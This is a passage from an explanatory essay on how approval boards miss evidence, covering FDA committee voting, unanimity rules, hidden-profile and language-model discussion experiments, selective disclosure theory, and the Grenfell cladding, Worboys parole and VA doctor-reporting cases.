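| Withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) | 4.4% |
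| First boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) | 17.9% |
| Stronger boxed warning, for drugs that already had one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) | 11.8% |

The raw figures all improved, but a drug that a committee reviewed in 2015 has had much less time to be withdrawn or given a warning than one reviewed in 2000. If we assume, for illustration, that the later drugs had half as much time, that alone would explain nearly all of the fall in withdrawals. Chance could also explain it, since there were only 11 withdrawals in total. On the same assumption, stronger warnings were more common than we would expect, and only the fall in first warnings still looks substantial.

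The researchers dealt with the problem more carefully by using a statistical model that accounts for how long each drug had been on the market. The results were similar. First warnings were significantly rarer after the change, the difference in withdrawals was not significant, and the estimate for stronger warnings was in the opposite direction from the one expected, though very imprecise. The model put the fall in the rate of first warnings at about 94 per cent. The size of that drop is hard to believe, because the estimate was based on only 20 first warnings and adjusted for more than a dozen other factors.

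Even the result for first warnings has another possible explanation. The share of drugs with a boxed warning from the day of approval rose from 39 per cent (27 of 70) before the change to 53 per cent (77 of 145) after it. The researchers think the committees had become better at spotting risks in time. But the FDA, after years of criticism over Vioxx, may have become readier to put warnings on labels at the outset, whatever its committees said. Either explanation would mean that fewer drugs needed a first warning later.

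The voting rule changed for every committee on the same day, so no committee kept the old rule for comparison. Other things changed at about the same time, including the FDA's rules on conflicts of interest, which became stricter. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* found that a law excluding members with financial ties sharply reduced the average expertise of the committees. Less expert members might well disagree more often, which would reduce unanimity without any change in herding or discussion. It is harder to see how they would recommend safer drugs. The *Management Science* researchers report that their results held when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change, compared meetings under the same chair, and included only committees where most members had served both before and after the change. These checks make a change of personnel a less likely explanation,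 but they can't rule out a general change in attitudes at the FDA.

The committees recommended 72 per cent of drugs after the change and 67 per cent before it, so they did not simply become stricter. Nobody can tell whether they refused fewer good drugs, since a drug that never reaches the market has no safety record. Simultaneous voting seems likely to have made members' votes more independent, and fairly likely to have improved the discussion. The evidence that it made patients safer is suggestive but limited.

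### Why requiring unanimity can backfire

A board that is worried about wrong approvals might require every member to vote yes. Suppose there are five members, each votes on his or her own evidence, and that evidence is right 70 per cent of the time. The board then approves an unsafe system only when all five have misleading evidence, which happens for about one in 400 unsafe systems. However, it also refuses 83 per cent of safe systems.

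Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed why members may not vote on their own evidence. Their argument was about juries, but it also applies to a board whose members vote without first sharing their evidence. Consider a member whose own evidence is unfavourable. Her vote makes a difference only if the other four all vote yes, since otherwise the board refuses anyway. If those four are voting on their evidence, all of them must have favourable evidence. Four favourable pieces of evidence and her one unfavourable piece make the odds of safety about 12.7 to 1, a probability of about 93 per cent. She should vote yes in that case, and her vote doesn't matter in any other, so she votes yes despite her own evidence.

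But the other members will reason the same way. If everybody always voted yes, the votes would reveal nothing, and she would do better to go by her own evidence again. In the stable result for this example, a member with unfavourable evidence votes yes 58 per cent of the time. At that rate, the others' yes votes are just informative enough to make yes and no equally good choices for her.

| Rule for a board of five | Approves an unsafe system | Refuses a safe system |
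|---|---|---|
| Majority, members follow their own evidence | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Unanimity, members follow their own evidence | 0.2% | 83.2% |
| Unanimity, members reason strategically | 17.8% | 48.8% |

Requiring unanimity for approval is thus slightly worse than a simple majority at keeping out unsafe systems, and far worse at letting in safe ones. As the board grows, the probability of approving an unsafe system rises towards 23 per cent under unanimity but falls towards zero under majority voting.

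People who have sat on a committee will recognize a rough version of this calculation, even if they may not perform it exactly: "If all the others are satisfied, my worry is probably nothing."

The argument depends on members not knowing each other's evidence, which they can share by talking. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had groups decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity, with and without a discussion first. Without discussion, the voting rules led to significantly different results, roughly as the theory predicts. When members could talk, most of them revealed their private evidence openly, the groups made better decisions, and the differences between the rules shrank. Members who want the same thing will agree on what the evidence supports once they have seen all of it, so the number of votes required hardly matters.

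That is encouraging, but the task made sharing unusually easy because each person had one simple clue and knew that the others had clues too. In a hidden profile, the important fact may never come up, and a member who has kept a doubt to herself is then in the same position as a voter in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model.

A board can instead require unanimity to end the discussion, and decide by majority. One dissatisfied member can then prolong the questioning but cannot veto the result. Canen and Iaryczower estimate that most FDA committees behave as if they had this rule, although it is not written down. They warn against applying it to every committee, since in their simulations a looser rule for ending discussion helped some committees but not others.

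### Genuine dissent and appointed dissent

Members who all arrive preferring the same option have little reason to look for evidence against it. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement helps. They had 135 groups of three choose which of four candidates to hire in a hidden profile task. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed found the right one significantly more often, even when every member preferred a wrong candidate, and did better still when one member already preferred the right candidate.

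The second result is the surprising one, because nobody in those groups was arguing for the right answer. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit from disagreement in their experiment. Disagreement probably helps because it makes people give their reasons, some of which are facts the others haven't heard. Klocke (2007) notes in *Decision Making in Small Groups* that groups in Schulz-Hardt's experiment were more likely to find the right candidate if they brought up and repeated more information.

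Boards most need a dissenter when everybody has formed the same opinion, but a chairman can't order people to disagree sincerely. The usual substitute is a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the favoured option. A devil's advocate may know nothing that the others don't, whereas someone who truly prefers another candidate has often read something that makes that candidate look good.

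*Information sampling and group decision making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) compared free discussion with a procedure in which members acted as advocates. The advocates brought up more facts, both shared and unshared. With practice they brought up still more unshared facts, but their decisions did not improve significantly.

Appointed dissent has also had mixed results among language models. When Li and colleagues told one of four copies of GPT-4.1 to take an adversarial stance, accuracy after discussion rose from 23 per cent to 49. Adding a second adversary lowered it to 34. On the same tasks, a single adversary cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 89 per cent to 31. An appointed critic may prompt a group that agrees too quickly to reconsider, but can also talk a group out of the right answer. A board can't determine from these results which effect a critic would have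 on it.

### Making it someone's job to know

Another remedy is to give each member a separate area to cover. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange during Discussion*, had students solve a murder mystery in groups of three, with each member receiving extra clues about one suspect. Groups discussed more of these clues when everybody knew who had extra information about which suspect. Telling each member privately about their own speciality was not enough. Knowing whom to ask seems to help the other members, and perhaps so does having a reason to believe the answer.

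Many boards already include a statistician, a doctor or a psychologist. In the FDA transcripts, committees with a wider mix of professions covered more in their discussions, as did committees whose members had sat together more often. These correlations may not be causal, since the FDA may assemble a more varied committee for a more complicated drug. Assigning areas to members can also miss information that is nobody's speciality. A statistician will know that she should speak about the trial design, but if she has heard about a fault from a former user of the product, she may not think it is her place to mention it.

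### Facts first, opinions later

Meetings often begin with members saying which way they are leaning. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions*, found that people who learned the others' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that came afterwards and were less likely to solve a hidden profile. The *Management Science* researchers similarly recommend, based on the FDA's experience, that members share their information freely and keep their judgements to themselves until the vote.

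This appears to conflict with the finding that open disagreement helps, but a board can do both in turn. It can collect the facts first, then let the disagreements come out, and only then vote. Li and colleagues tried a short procedure of this kind on language models. In each of two opening rounds, every copy gave one or two facts that it considered relevant to the decision, and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each copy then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The procedure did not tell the copies that their information differed. They ran it five times on each of 18 tasks, with these results:

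| Model | Ordinary discussion | Structured procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% |

These effects are much larger than those of appointed dissent. An extra copy that acted as secretary, summarising the discussion after every round, could record only what somebody had said. It helped GPT-4.1 less, bringing it to only 24 per cent, although Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71 per cent.

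The same procedure may help less in a boardroom. In tasks like the evacuation, each copy has a single private fact, so asking for one or two facts in each round may come close to asking for everything. A board member may have thirty facts and must guess which ones the others lack. The copies also had their information in front of them and no reputation to protect. No comparable test on a working board has shown that the procedure leads to better approvals. Results with human board members have been poor so far. Coffeng and colleagues tried two discussion procedures in their experiment with Dutch boards, and most groups still missed the best candidate.

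In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used a program to steer the discussion between language models. After every message, the program estimates how far the models agree, whether the message added anything new, and whether the models are becoming confident without good reason. It then chooses which model speaks next and prompts it to contribute a new fact, explain a disagreement or challenge the leading answer. Across 12 language models, the best version reached the right answer on the HiddenBench tasks 83 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent when the models spoke in a fixed order.

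The researchers removed the program's requests one at a time to find out which mattered. Accuracy fell most when the program could no longer prompt a model that had said little to give facts that would help decide between the options. Removing the challenges to the leading answer made only a modest difference. Unlike a chairman, the program can test each possible request on copies of the discussion before choosing one. But a chairman could apply its rule for finding missing facts without a computer, by asking whoever has spoken least.

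## How does a file reach the board with pieces missing?

Rules for voting and discussion can only bring out what some board member already knows. Applicants know much more because they run the tests and receive the complaints, and they usually decide what goes into the file. Other organisations also leave gaps, as public bodies did in the Parole Board's file on the sex offender John Worboys, but applicants have an obvious motive. Selective disclosure means passing on favourable evidence and holding back unfavourable evidence, and two economists argued in 1981 that it should not work.

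### Why silence should give an applicant away

Sanford Grossman, writing about sellers and warranties, and Paul Milgrom, writing about salesmen, published the argument separately. In it, a seller knows how good his product is, and the buyer knows that he knows. The seller can prove the quality at no cost. He can keep quiet but can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can check whatever he shows her.

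Say that quality runs from 1 to 5, with each score equally common, and that the buyer pays more for a product she believes to be better. The argument then goes in steps:

1. A buyer who thinks nothing of a missing score assumes the average, which is 3.
2. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 can do better than that by showing their scores, so they do. The silent sellers now have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and their average is 2.
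3. The buyer realises this and assumes a 2 whenever she sees no score. Sellers with a 3 now gain by showing theirs, and the average among those still silent falls to 1.5.
4. Once the buyer assumes 1.5, sellers with a 2 show their scores too. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain, so the buyer can take silence as proof of the lowest score.

Every seller but the worst wants to distinguish himself from the sellers below him, so buyers learn everything even if no law requires disclosure. A board could apply this argument by treating every missing test as a failed one. Applicants with results better than a failure would then submit them.

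### When there may be nothing to send

In 1985, Ronald Dye analyzed what company managers tell investors who don't know whether the managers have any evidence. A board faces the same problem when a manufacturer sends no test result. The manufacturer may be hiding a bad result, or it may never have run the test. It can't easily prove that it has no result, so the board can't tell the two cases apart.

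Change the example so that half the sellers have no score, for reasons unconnected with quality. Their products average 3. A buyer who assumed the worst of every silent seller would be badly wrong about most of them, so she raises her estimate, which gives the sellers with low scores somewhere to hide. The process settles with the 1s and 2s silent. Out of every ten sellers, five have no score, one is hiding a 1, one is hiding a 2 and three show what they have. The average quality among the seven silent sellers is

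(5 × 3 + 1 + 2) ÷ 7 ≈ 2.6

A seller with a 2 does better by keeping quiet, and a seller with a 3 does better by showing it, so nobody has a reason to change. (If only one seller in ten lacks a score, only the 1s stay silent.)

This buyer is not naive, and her estimate of 2.6 is exactly right on average, but she still pays too much for the worst products and too little to the honest sellers who have nothing to show. She would have to find out which sellers had run the test, since being more suspicious would not help her.

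### What a missing result is worth

Real applicants don't calculate so exactly, but a board can still work out what a missing result means if it knows roughly how often applicants send good and bad ones. Suppose 1,000 products are tested and 200 have bad results. Applicants pass on 95 per cent of the good results and 20 per cent of the bad ones.

| | Result arrives | No result arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
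| Good result | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Bad result | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The board receives no results for 200 products, 160 of which had bad results. A missing result therefore has an 80 per cent chance of being bad. A board that treats missing results as uninformative will keep estimating that chance at 20 per cent.

The board starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the result is good. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 16 (5 to 80), which brings the odds to 1 to 4. One missing result is therefore stronger evidence than any two of the private concerns in the earlier four-member board example, which together counted 9 to 1 against safety.

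The figure of 80 per cent assumes that everyone ran the test. If some applicants did not, and their products are no better or worse than the rest, silence means much less:

| Share of applicants who ran the test | Chance that a silent applicant's product failed, or would fail |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 10% | 21% |

Even one untested product in ten makes a large difference. Most applicants who ran the test send the result, so untested products make up a large share of the files without one. In practice, an applicant who suspects that a product will fail may avoid testing it, in which case the lower figures in the table are too low.

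Carelessness has the same effect as ignorance, because it helps applicants with bad results hide them. If every applicant has a result, but all the bad results are withheld and only half of the good ones are sent because nobody minds when they aren't, the chance that a missing result was bad is 29 per cent.

### Do people read silence sceptically enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the 1981 argument in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. Everybody knew the sender had a number, so silence could not mean ignorance. If both players reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom supposed, senders would reveal every number above 1 and receivers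 would guess 1 whenever they heard nothing.

Senders revealed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. The researchers also asked players what they expected of each other. Senders' expectations of receivers' responses were accurate on average, and the senders who withheld more expected to gain by it. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the numbers they didn't see.

A moderate lack of scepticism among receivers is enough to stop the argument at an early step. If receivers never guess lower than 2.5 when they hear nothing, senders with a 1 or a 2 do better by staying silent, and they can do so indefinitely.

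Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. Someone who sees, round after round, which numbers the silent senders were hiding can learn to guess lower. Approval boards rarely get such feedback. A board that renews an approval with a test missing from the file will normally learn the result only if something goes wrong, and perhaps not even then. The players also had only one number to think about and a partner whose motives were plain, whereas a board member may not notice that anything is missing from a long file. The experiment shows that people can fail to draw the right conclusion from silence even when the task makes it easy, but it can't show how often certifiers do so.

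### The Grenfell cladding certificate

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The flames spread so quickly mainly because of the cladding, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024). The panels, Reynobond 55 PE, had a 3 mm sheet of polyethylene between two thin sheets of aluminium. A French company, Arconic Architectural Products, made them and used a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial body that assesses building products, to help sell them in Britain.

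Builders could rivet the panels flat to a frame, or have them folded into box shapes called cassettes and hang those on rails. In December 2004 CSTB, the French testing organisation for the construction industry, burned both forms on Arconic's instructions. The riveted panels appeared to earn a B on the European scale, which runs from A1 down to F. CSTB stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panels were giving off too much heat.

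Arconic's staff dismissed the second result as a rogue. They did not test the cassettes again until 2011, and they told customers that the product was Class B in either form. Even the first result may not have been sound. In a 2016 internal email, Claude Wehrle, a technical manager, wrote that the company had got its B by "arranging" the system to pass. The Inquiry thought it more likely than not that the test did not represent normal use. The 1981 argument depends on whatever a seller shows being true, which was doubtful here.

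When Arconic applied for the certificate in February 2007, it was supposed to list all relevant test data from the previous three years. Both 2004 tests fell within that period, but Arconic listed neither. In May a BBA project manager, Hamo Gregorian, asked for fire data on the standard panel. Wehrle sent the riveted result and called it "the fire reaction certificate for our product". The BBA did not know that a cassette test existed, which put it in the same position as Dye's buyer.

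The BBA could have noticed, however, that its file contained no cassette test. CSTB had written on the riveted result that the classification applied only to riveted panels, but the certificate was going to cover both riveted and cassette panels. Gregorian told the Inquiry that he considered the fixing method irrelevant because the BBA was assessing the panel as it left the factory. The Inquiry called this approach fundamentally unsound, because nobody installs a panel in that state and the European test cannot be run on one.

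The BBA issued the certificate on 14 January 2008. It covered riveted panels and cassettes without distinguishing between them, and stated that they "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface", which was the standard in English guidance for cladding on tall buildings. Arconic had never given the BBA a test report that showed the standard panel reaching Class 0. Wehrle had reviewed the drafts at least three times, and Gregorian accepted his proposed wording each time.

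### Two reviews

The BBA reviewed its certificates at least once every three years. Between reviews, the contract obliged Arconic to report any new information about the product immediately. This is what each of them learned and did over the next seven years:

| Date | Arconic | BBA |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | Learns that CSTB has stopped a second cassette test early | Completes its first review and confirms the certificate until 2014 |
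| October 2011 | Receives a Class E rating for cassettes | |
| October 2013 | | Begins its second review and asks Arconic for information |
| January 2014 | Has both forms rated Class E | Is still waiting for a reply |
| December 2014 | Has riveted panels rated C and cassettes E | Asks again |
| January 2015 | Has still not supplied the information | Completes the review without it |

In the first review, the BBA asked for items such as a list of customers, current technical literature and a letter from CSTB about any changes in materials or manufacture. Arconic sent exactly what the BBA requested. Two weeks earlier, Wehrle had sent the 2004 cassette result back to CSTB to ask whether it might earn a D. Arconic also withheld a new result for the riveted panels from the BBA, even though it was slightly better.

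The BBA began the second review with a more searching request, for written confirmation that nothing had changed that would invalidate the certificate. By February 2014 Arconic could not have confirmed this truthfully, and an honest refusal would have revealed the new ratings. It could avoid both lying and revealing the ratings only by not replying.

Maria Barbeito, the project manager, sent six emails between October 2013 and May 2014 and telephoned at least twice. She reached Wehrle in July, repeated the request, and later complained that he was very nice on the telephone but never sent anything. Her successor, Valentina Amoroso, had a degree in materials engineering but no experience of cladding or fire regulations. She set a deadline of 20 January 2015. By then, according to the Inquiry, the BBA had written to Arconic at least twelve times.

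Two days after the deadline, Amoroso told Arconic that the BBA would finish its review "with the material in hand", according to Inside Housing's report from the hearings, *BBA published ‘materially wrong’ certificate on Grenfell cladding*. This material was what the BBA already had, plus Arconic's website, data sheets and brochures. When Arconic didn't respond, the BBA therefore filled the gap with the company's own advertising, which was about the most selective source it could have chosen. CSTB's website had carried summaries of the C and E ratings since early December, but nobody at the BBA acted on them.

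The Inquiry found that the BBA closed the review in April 2015 and recommended reissuing the certificate but never did so, although press reports described an updated certificate of 2015. The 2008 text therefore remained in circulation. Arconic's sales representative had sent that text to the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower in April 2014. The order for the panels was confirmed on 18 March 2015, eight weeks after the BBA decided to go ahead. A suspension in January might have prompted questions before then, although the contractor had already had the certificate for nine months.

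### How the certifier explained itself

Amoroso told the Inquiry that it was "not unusual" for certificate holders to ignore a review. The BBA's policy was to refuse renewal only if a holder would not let its inspectors into the factory. It also did not formally ask for new test data, which she accepted was a "major gap", according to Construction Management's *Grenfell*. Staff assumed the fire rating would stay the same unless the manufacturer changed the product. But under their own terms, the European classification reports expired after five years, so Arconic would have had to retest the panels anyway.

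The team was also under some time pressure. Inside Housing reported an email in which Amoroso's manager mentioned the team's position on a "leader board" of closed reviews. She said this was a joke, but that there was pressure to finish reviews before the financial year ended in March.

John Albon, the BBA's chief scientific officer, testified a week later that its procedures were not "designed to cope" with a manufacturer that deliberately withheld fire tests, and that "we may well have been naive" (Housing Today, 2021). His colleagues seemed to have thought it disproportionate to withdraw a certificate over a lack of communication while Arconic was still cooperating with factory inspections.

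This explanation has some merit, because if most holders fail to answer, including those with nothing to hide, one more unanswered letter is weak evidence of a bad result. But the BBA helped make that evidence weak by letting holders ignore requests without losing their certificates. They had little reason to reply, so honest and dishonest holders behaved alike. Arconic's failure to respond to twelve written requests over fifteen months also went well beyond ordinary neglect, and the Inquiry described it as "exceptional and extreme".

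### What the Inquiry found, and what changed

The Inquiry found deliberate and dishonest concealment by the manufacturer, Arconic, which had withheld the cassette test from the BBA and followed a "sustained and deliberate strategy" of selling the panels on a statement about fire performance that it knew to be false. The concealment lasted from 2005 until after the fire, according to BBC News' *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths*. Wehrle declined to give evidence in person, so the findings about him depend on his written statement and on documents. In a 2010 email about the cassettes' failure to reach Class B, he wrote that the company had to keep it "VERY CONFIDENTIAL". Claude Schmidt, the president of the French company, accepted in evidence that Arconic had dishonestly concealed the true position from the market.

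The parent company rejects this. In a reply in The Independent, it said it "did not conceal information from or mislead any certification body, customer, or the public", and it denies that its subsidiary sold an unsafe product. During the Inquiry, Arconic's lawyers argued that the certificate stated only what the panels could achieve, and that a product can have several ratings depending on how it is tested. The Inquiry considered these arguments "wholly unrealistic". A product can have several ratings, but that makes the missing result more important to a designer, who needs to know which rating applies to the form of panel on the building.

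The Inquiry faulted the BBA's competence and independence. It called the decision of January 2015 "inexplicable" and said that the BBA should have threatened to suspend the certificate, then suspended it if the information still did not come. Nobody at the BBA had expertise in how materials react to fire. The Construction Index's *Grenfell conclusions systematic dishonesty and widespread incompetence* quotes the Inquiry's criticism of the BBA's "inappropriate desire to please its customers". The Inquiry accepted that Arconic had deceived the BBA, but added that with robust processes "that could not have happened". Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* quotes a similar verdict that the manufacturers' dishonest strategies succeeded "in large measure due to the incompetence of the BBA".

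The last of these judgements may be a little too strong for 2008. A more careful certifier would have asked for a cassette test, but a company prepared to conceal one result might have found another way to mislead. The BBA is much harder to excuse for 2015, when it knew it lacked information it had itself called essential.

The BBA learned of the C and E ratings only in February 2018, when a BBC journalist sent it the reports. It suspended the certificate that November, after reading about the 2004 cassette test in an expert's report to the Inquiry, and withdrew it in March 2019.

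By the end of 2015 the BBA had begun to record, for later reviewers, when it had completed a review without the holder's cooperation. The paperwork from the Reynobond review had not mentioned the unanswered requests. In March 2021, according to Housing Today, Albon told the Inquiry that the BBA would now suspend a certificate if the holder did not respond.

A credible threat of suspension should make a missing result more informative, because holders with good results now have a reason to send them. In the invented figures above, when the share of good results sent in rose from 50 to 95 per cent, the chance that a missing result was bad rose from 29 to 80 per cent. The new rule would have applied to Arconic in 2015, but it would have made no difference in 2011, because the BBA had not asked about fire tests and Arconic answered every question it did ask.

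## What happened when boards approved people on partial files?

Arconic could mislead the BBA because it controlled most of the evidence about its panels. A person who comes before a board usually controls less of the evidence, since police forces, courts, hospitals and employers keep their own records. Those records can still fail to reach the people who decide, as happened with a London taxi driver who applied for parole, doctors at American veterans' hospitals, and a Navy contractor who still had his security clearance on the day he killed 12 people.

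### What the parole panel read about John Worboys

John Worboys drugged women in the back of his taxi and assaulted many of them. In March 2009 a jury convicted him of 19 offences against 12 women, including one rape, and the judge gave him an indeterminate sentence with a minimum of eight years. He denied everything until May 2015, nine months before the minimum term ended. He then admitted only the offences against those 12 women.

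A first panel refused to release him that September. A second panel, of three members, heard the case in November 2017. Three psychologists told it that he was a low risk. His solicitors had engaged two of them for this review and the third for an earlier report. A senior prison psychologist and the prison and probation staff opposed release. On 26 December the panel directed his release straight from a top-security prison. Only six people, excluding recalled prisoners, had been released that way in the previous financial year. In its letter, the panel wrote that he took "full responsibility" and had "learnt to be open and honest with professionals".

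Two women, known as DSD and NBV, challenged the decision in court. The judges, Leveson, Jay and Garnham (2018), in *DSD & NBV v Parole Board & ors*, compared what the panel had read with what existed. The dossier contained a pre-sentence report and the psychologists' reports. It also mentioned several times that more than 80 possible victims had come forward and that some had sued the Metropolitan Police. It did not contain any of the following:

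| Missing evidence | Who held it | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's sentencing remarks | The trial court | They cited a psychiatric report, also missing, that called him a high continuing risk to women |
| The prosecution's opening speech | The prosecutors | It outlined the allegations, which he was now playing down |
| Details of what police found in his car | The police | The items included strips of Nytol, a sleeping pill that he claimed to have used only once |
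| DSD's witness statement | DSD and her lawyers | She described an attack in May 2003, but he dated his first offence to 2005 or 2006 |
| The 2014 judgment in the case against the police | Anyone who looked it up | The judge found that he had committed more than 105 rapes and sexual assaults |
| His settlement of 11 civil claims for about £241,000 | Worboys | Eight of the claims did not concern offences of which the jury had convicted him |

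Some of this evidence had limits. Worboys took no part in the 2014 case, so its findings did not bind him, and the police had not disputed the number of attacks. He settled the civil claims without admitting liability. But the panel could have used the evidence to test his claim that the break-up of a relationship in 2005 or 2006 triggered his offending, which can't be true if he was attacking women in 2003.

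The panel could also have tested his account against the dossier itself. In August 2017 he told one psychologist that he first offended in the autumn of 2006, and in September he told another that it was December 2005. The judges read the chair's notes of the hearing and found no question from the panel about whether his account was reliable.

### Why the court quashed the release

The judges called the decision "surprising and concerning" but concluded, with some hesitation, that it was not irrational, meaning that a sensible panel could have reached it on the evidence in the dossier. They also rejected the argument that the law requires a panel to consider possible further offences in every case, because evidence of such offences is often unavailable and sometimes irrelevant.

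The judges did think it irrational that the Worboys panel had made no further inquiries. One reason was that prosecutors had taken 14 women's cases to trial out of more than 80. If Worboys had attacked only the 12 women in the convictions, the prosecutors must have picked out almost exactly the true allegations and left out all the false ones, which was unlikely. The panel also knew that he had lied for at least six years, and it should have noticed that nothing in the dossier came from the police or the prosecutors.

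The Parole Board's lawyers argued that a panel can't decide whether a prisoner is guilty of crimes that no court has tried. The judges agreed, but said a panel can still use evidence of such crimes to assess risk and check whether the prisoner is telling the truth.

It was enough for the judges that they could not be confident the missing material would have made no difference. They did not have to find that it would have led the panel to refuse release. The Board's present rule for setting aside a release is stricter, since the missing information must be enough to have changed the decision. In its summary, the High Court (2018) stressed that it had not held that Worboys must stay in prison, and it left the assessment of his risk to a new panel.

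Clarke, in *The Worboys Parole Board Decision*, thought the court probably reached the right outcome, but by the wrong reasoning. He found it odd that the court held the failure to investigate irrational but not the decision that rested on it, especially as the court's reasons for doubting both were almost the same. He also warned that parole panels would not know when they had to investigate, because the court had made the duty depend on the facts of each case. He would have relied instead on public bodies' duty to have due regard to eliminating discrimination and harassment.

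The apparent contradiction can be resolved, since a doctor who correctly reads a blurred X-ray may still be at fault for not ordering a clear one. Clarke's practical worry is harder to answer, because a panel that misjudges how much to investigate will find out only when somebody sues. His solution would not help much in cases unrelated to equality, such as that of a burglar whose file lacks a police report.

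### Did the missing evidence matter?

A new panel refused to release John Worboys after a paper hearing in October 2018, according to Police Professional's *John Worboys will remain in prison for at least two years*. More women came forward, and in December 2019 he pleaded guilty to four further offences, the earliest from 2001, and received two life sentences.

When he came up for parole again, the Parole Board's *Paper Decision* (2026) refused release that April and said it was clear that he had lied to the psychologists and to the 2017 panel. By 2019 he had accepted that he had 90 victims. This confirms the judges' suspicions about his honesty with evidence they did not have.

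It is less clear how much the missing evidence should have changed the assessment of his risk. One of the psychologists who recommended release in 2017 says her advice is arguably still valid, because the factors behind his offending were already known. The 2026 panel disagreed and said the number of victims had to count. Worboys conceded he did not yet meet the test for release, and his lawyer asked for a decision on the papers.

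The 2017 panel had also relied partly on a statistical score that rated his risk of sexual offending as low. The panel noted that the score might be low because he had no relevant earlier convictions and a court had sentenced him only once. Such a score is not an independent check on an incomplete file, because it uses the same incomplete record of convictions. By 2026 a different score, for sexual offences involving contact, put him at high risk.

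### How the parole rules changed

The court also struck down the rule that made parole proceedings secret. The two women had learned of the release from the press and could not see the reasons until they were already in court. Lincoln's Inn, a professional society of barristers, lists the changes the government announced in 2018: a way to have decisions reconsidered, summaries of decisions for anyone who asks, better contact with victims and a review of all the rules. The Parole Board's *Application for a Public Hearing in the case of R Cummins* (2026) states that the chair of the Board can now order a public hearing if that is in the interests of justice. Openness helps outsiders notice a gap in the file, although usually after the panel has seen it. Under the rules, the file still has to include the sentencing remarks only "if available", as in 2017.

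The Supreme Court provided a more direct remedy in 2023. *Secretary of State for Justice v Glyn Razzell* (Cheema-Grubb, 2026) sets out how panels must now deal with allegations that have not been proved in court. A panel should try to establish whether an allegation is true. If it can't, it should find out what it can about the circumstances. If it still can't decide but sees a serious possibility that the allegation is true, it may give the allegation whatever weight it thinks right. In 2026 the Worboys panel used this approach to accept the 2014 judgment as important evidence of how many women he had attacked.

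Panels must also be satisfied that a prisoner poses "no more than a minimal risk" of committing another offence that causes serious harm. In the most serious cases, the Justice Secretary can now have a release referred to the High Court, which decides the question afresh. Razzell's was the first such case to reach a full hearing. He was serving life for the murder of his wife, whose body nobody has found, and he maintained his innocence. Helen's Law requires a panel to take account of a killer's failure to reveal where the remains are, and the reasons for it, but does not make that failure decisive.

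Glyn Razzell's psychology files recorded allegations that he had been violent to his wife before the murder. Three panels heard about the allegations, but none assessed them in the structured way that the guidance now requires. In January 2026, a fourth panel with a 1,187-page dossier made that assessment and directed his release. The High Court then quashed the decision, according to *High Court blocks Glyn Razzell release over Linda Razzell body* (Bennett, 2026). The panel and the court each read much the same evidence carefully and reached opposite results, so a fuller file does not guarantee agreement.

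### Doctors whom hospitals did not report

The National Practitioner Data Bank depends on hospitals to report long restrictions of a doctor's privileges and resignations by doctors under investigation. If a hospital doesn't report one, the next hospital to search the data bank won't find it.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a policy requiring its more than 170 medical facilities to report doctors in the same circumstances. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has twice examined whether they do. GAO's *VA Health Care* (2017) found that five medical centres had failed to report eight of the nine doctors they should have reported. The nine were among 148 providers (Becker's Hospital Review's figure) whose care had raised concerns between October 2013 and March 2017. GAO blamed poor understanding of the policy and weak oversight,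 according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *GAO report on VA healthcare recommends actions needed to ensure provider qualifications*. The staff had no obvious plan to conceal anything.

Nine cases can't establish a national rate. Even if they were a random sample, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 50 to nearly 100 per cent. But a rate in that range would make a clean search almost worthless. Suppose that 2 in 100 applicants have a history that an earlier hospital should have reported. If hospitals report one such doctor in nine, a clean search lowers the chance of a hidden history from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent if they report eight in nine.

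GAO returned to the subject in *Veterans Health Care* (2026), which covers 104 providers with possible problems at five facilities between January 2020 and July 2024. For seven of them, the facilities never started the process of deciding whether to report them to the data bank or to state licensing boards. Two facilities had each dismissed a provider and written on the exit form that reporting to the state should begin at once, but neither could show that reporting had begun. Another facility put a doctor on the wrong kind of suspension, one meant for matters such as long illness. The doctor resigned during the investigation, and because of the error, nobody considered a report to the data bank.

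The older study's eight in nine and the newer study's seven in 104 are not directly comparable. The nine were doctors whom the centres definitely should have reported, whereas the 104 were all the providers with possible concerns, and GAO did not say how many of the seven deserved a report. The newer study shows that reports can arrive so late that a doctor could find another job first. VA policy suggests 100 days for a report to a state licensing board. Of 28 such reports, 18 took between 104 and 763 days, and for five more GAO could not work out the time from the documents.

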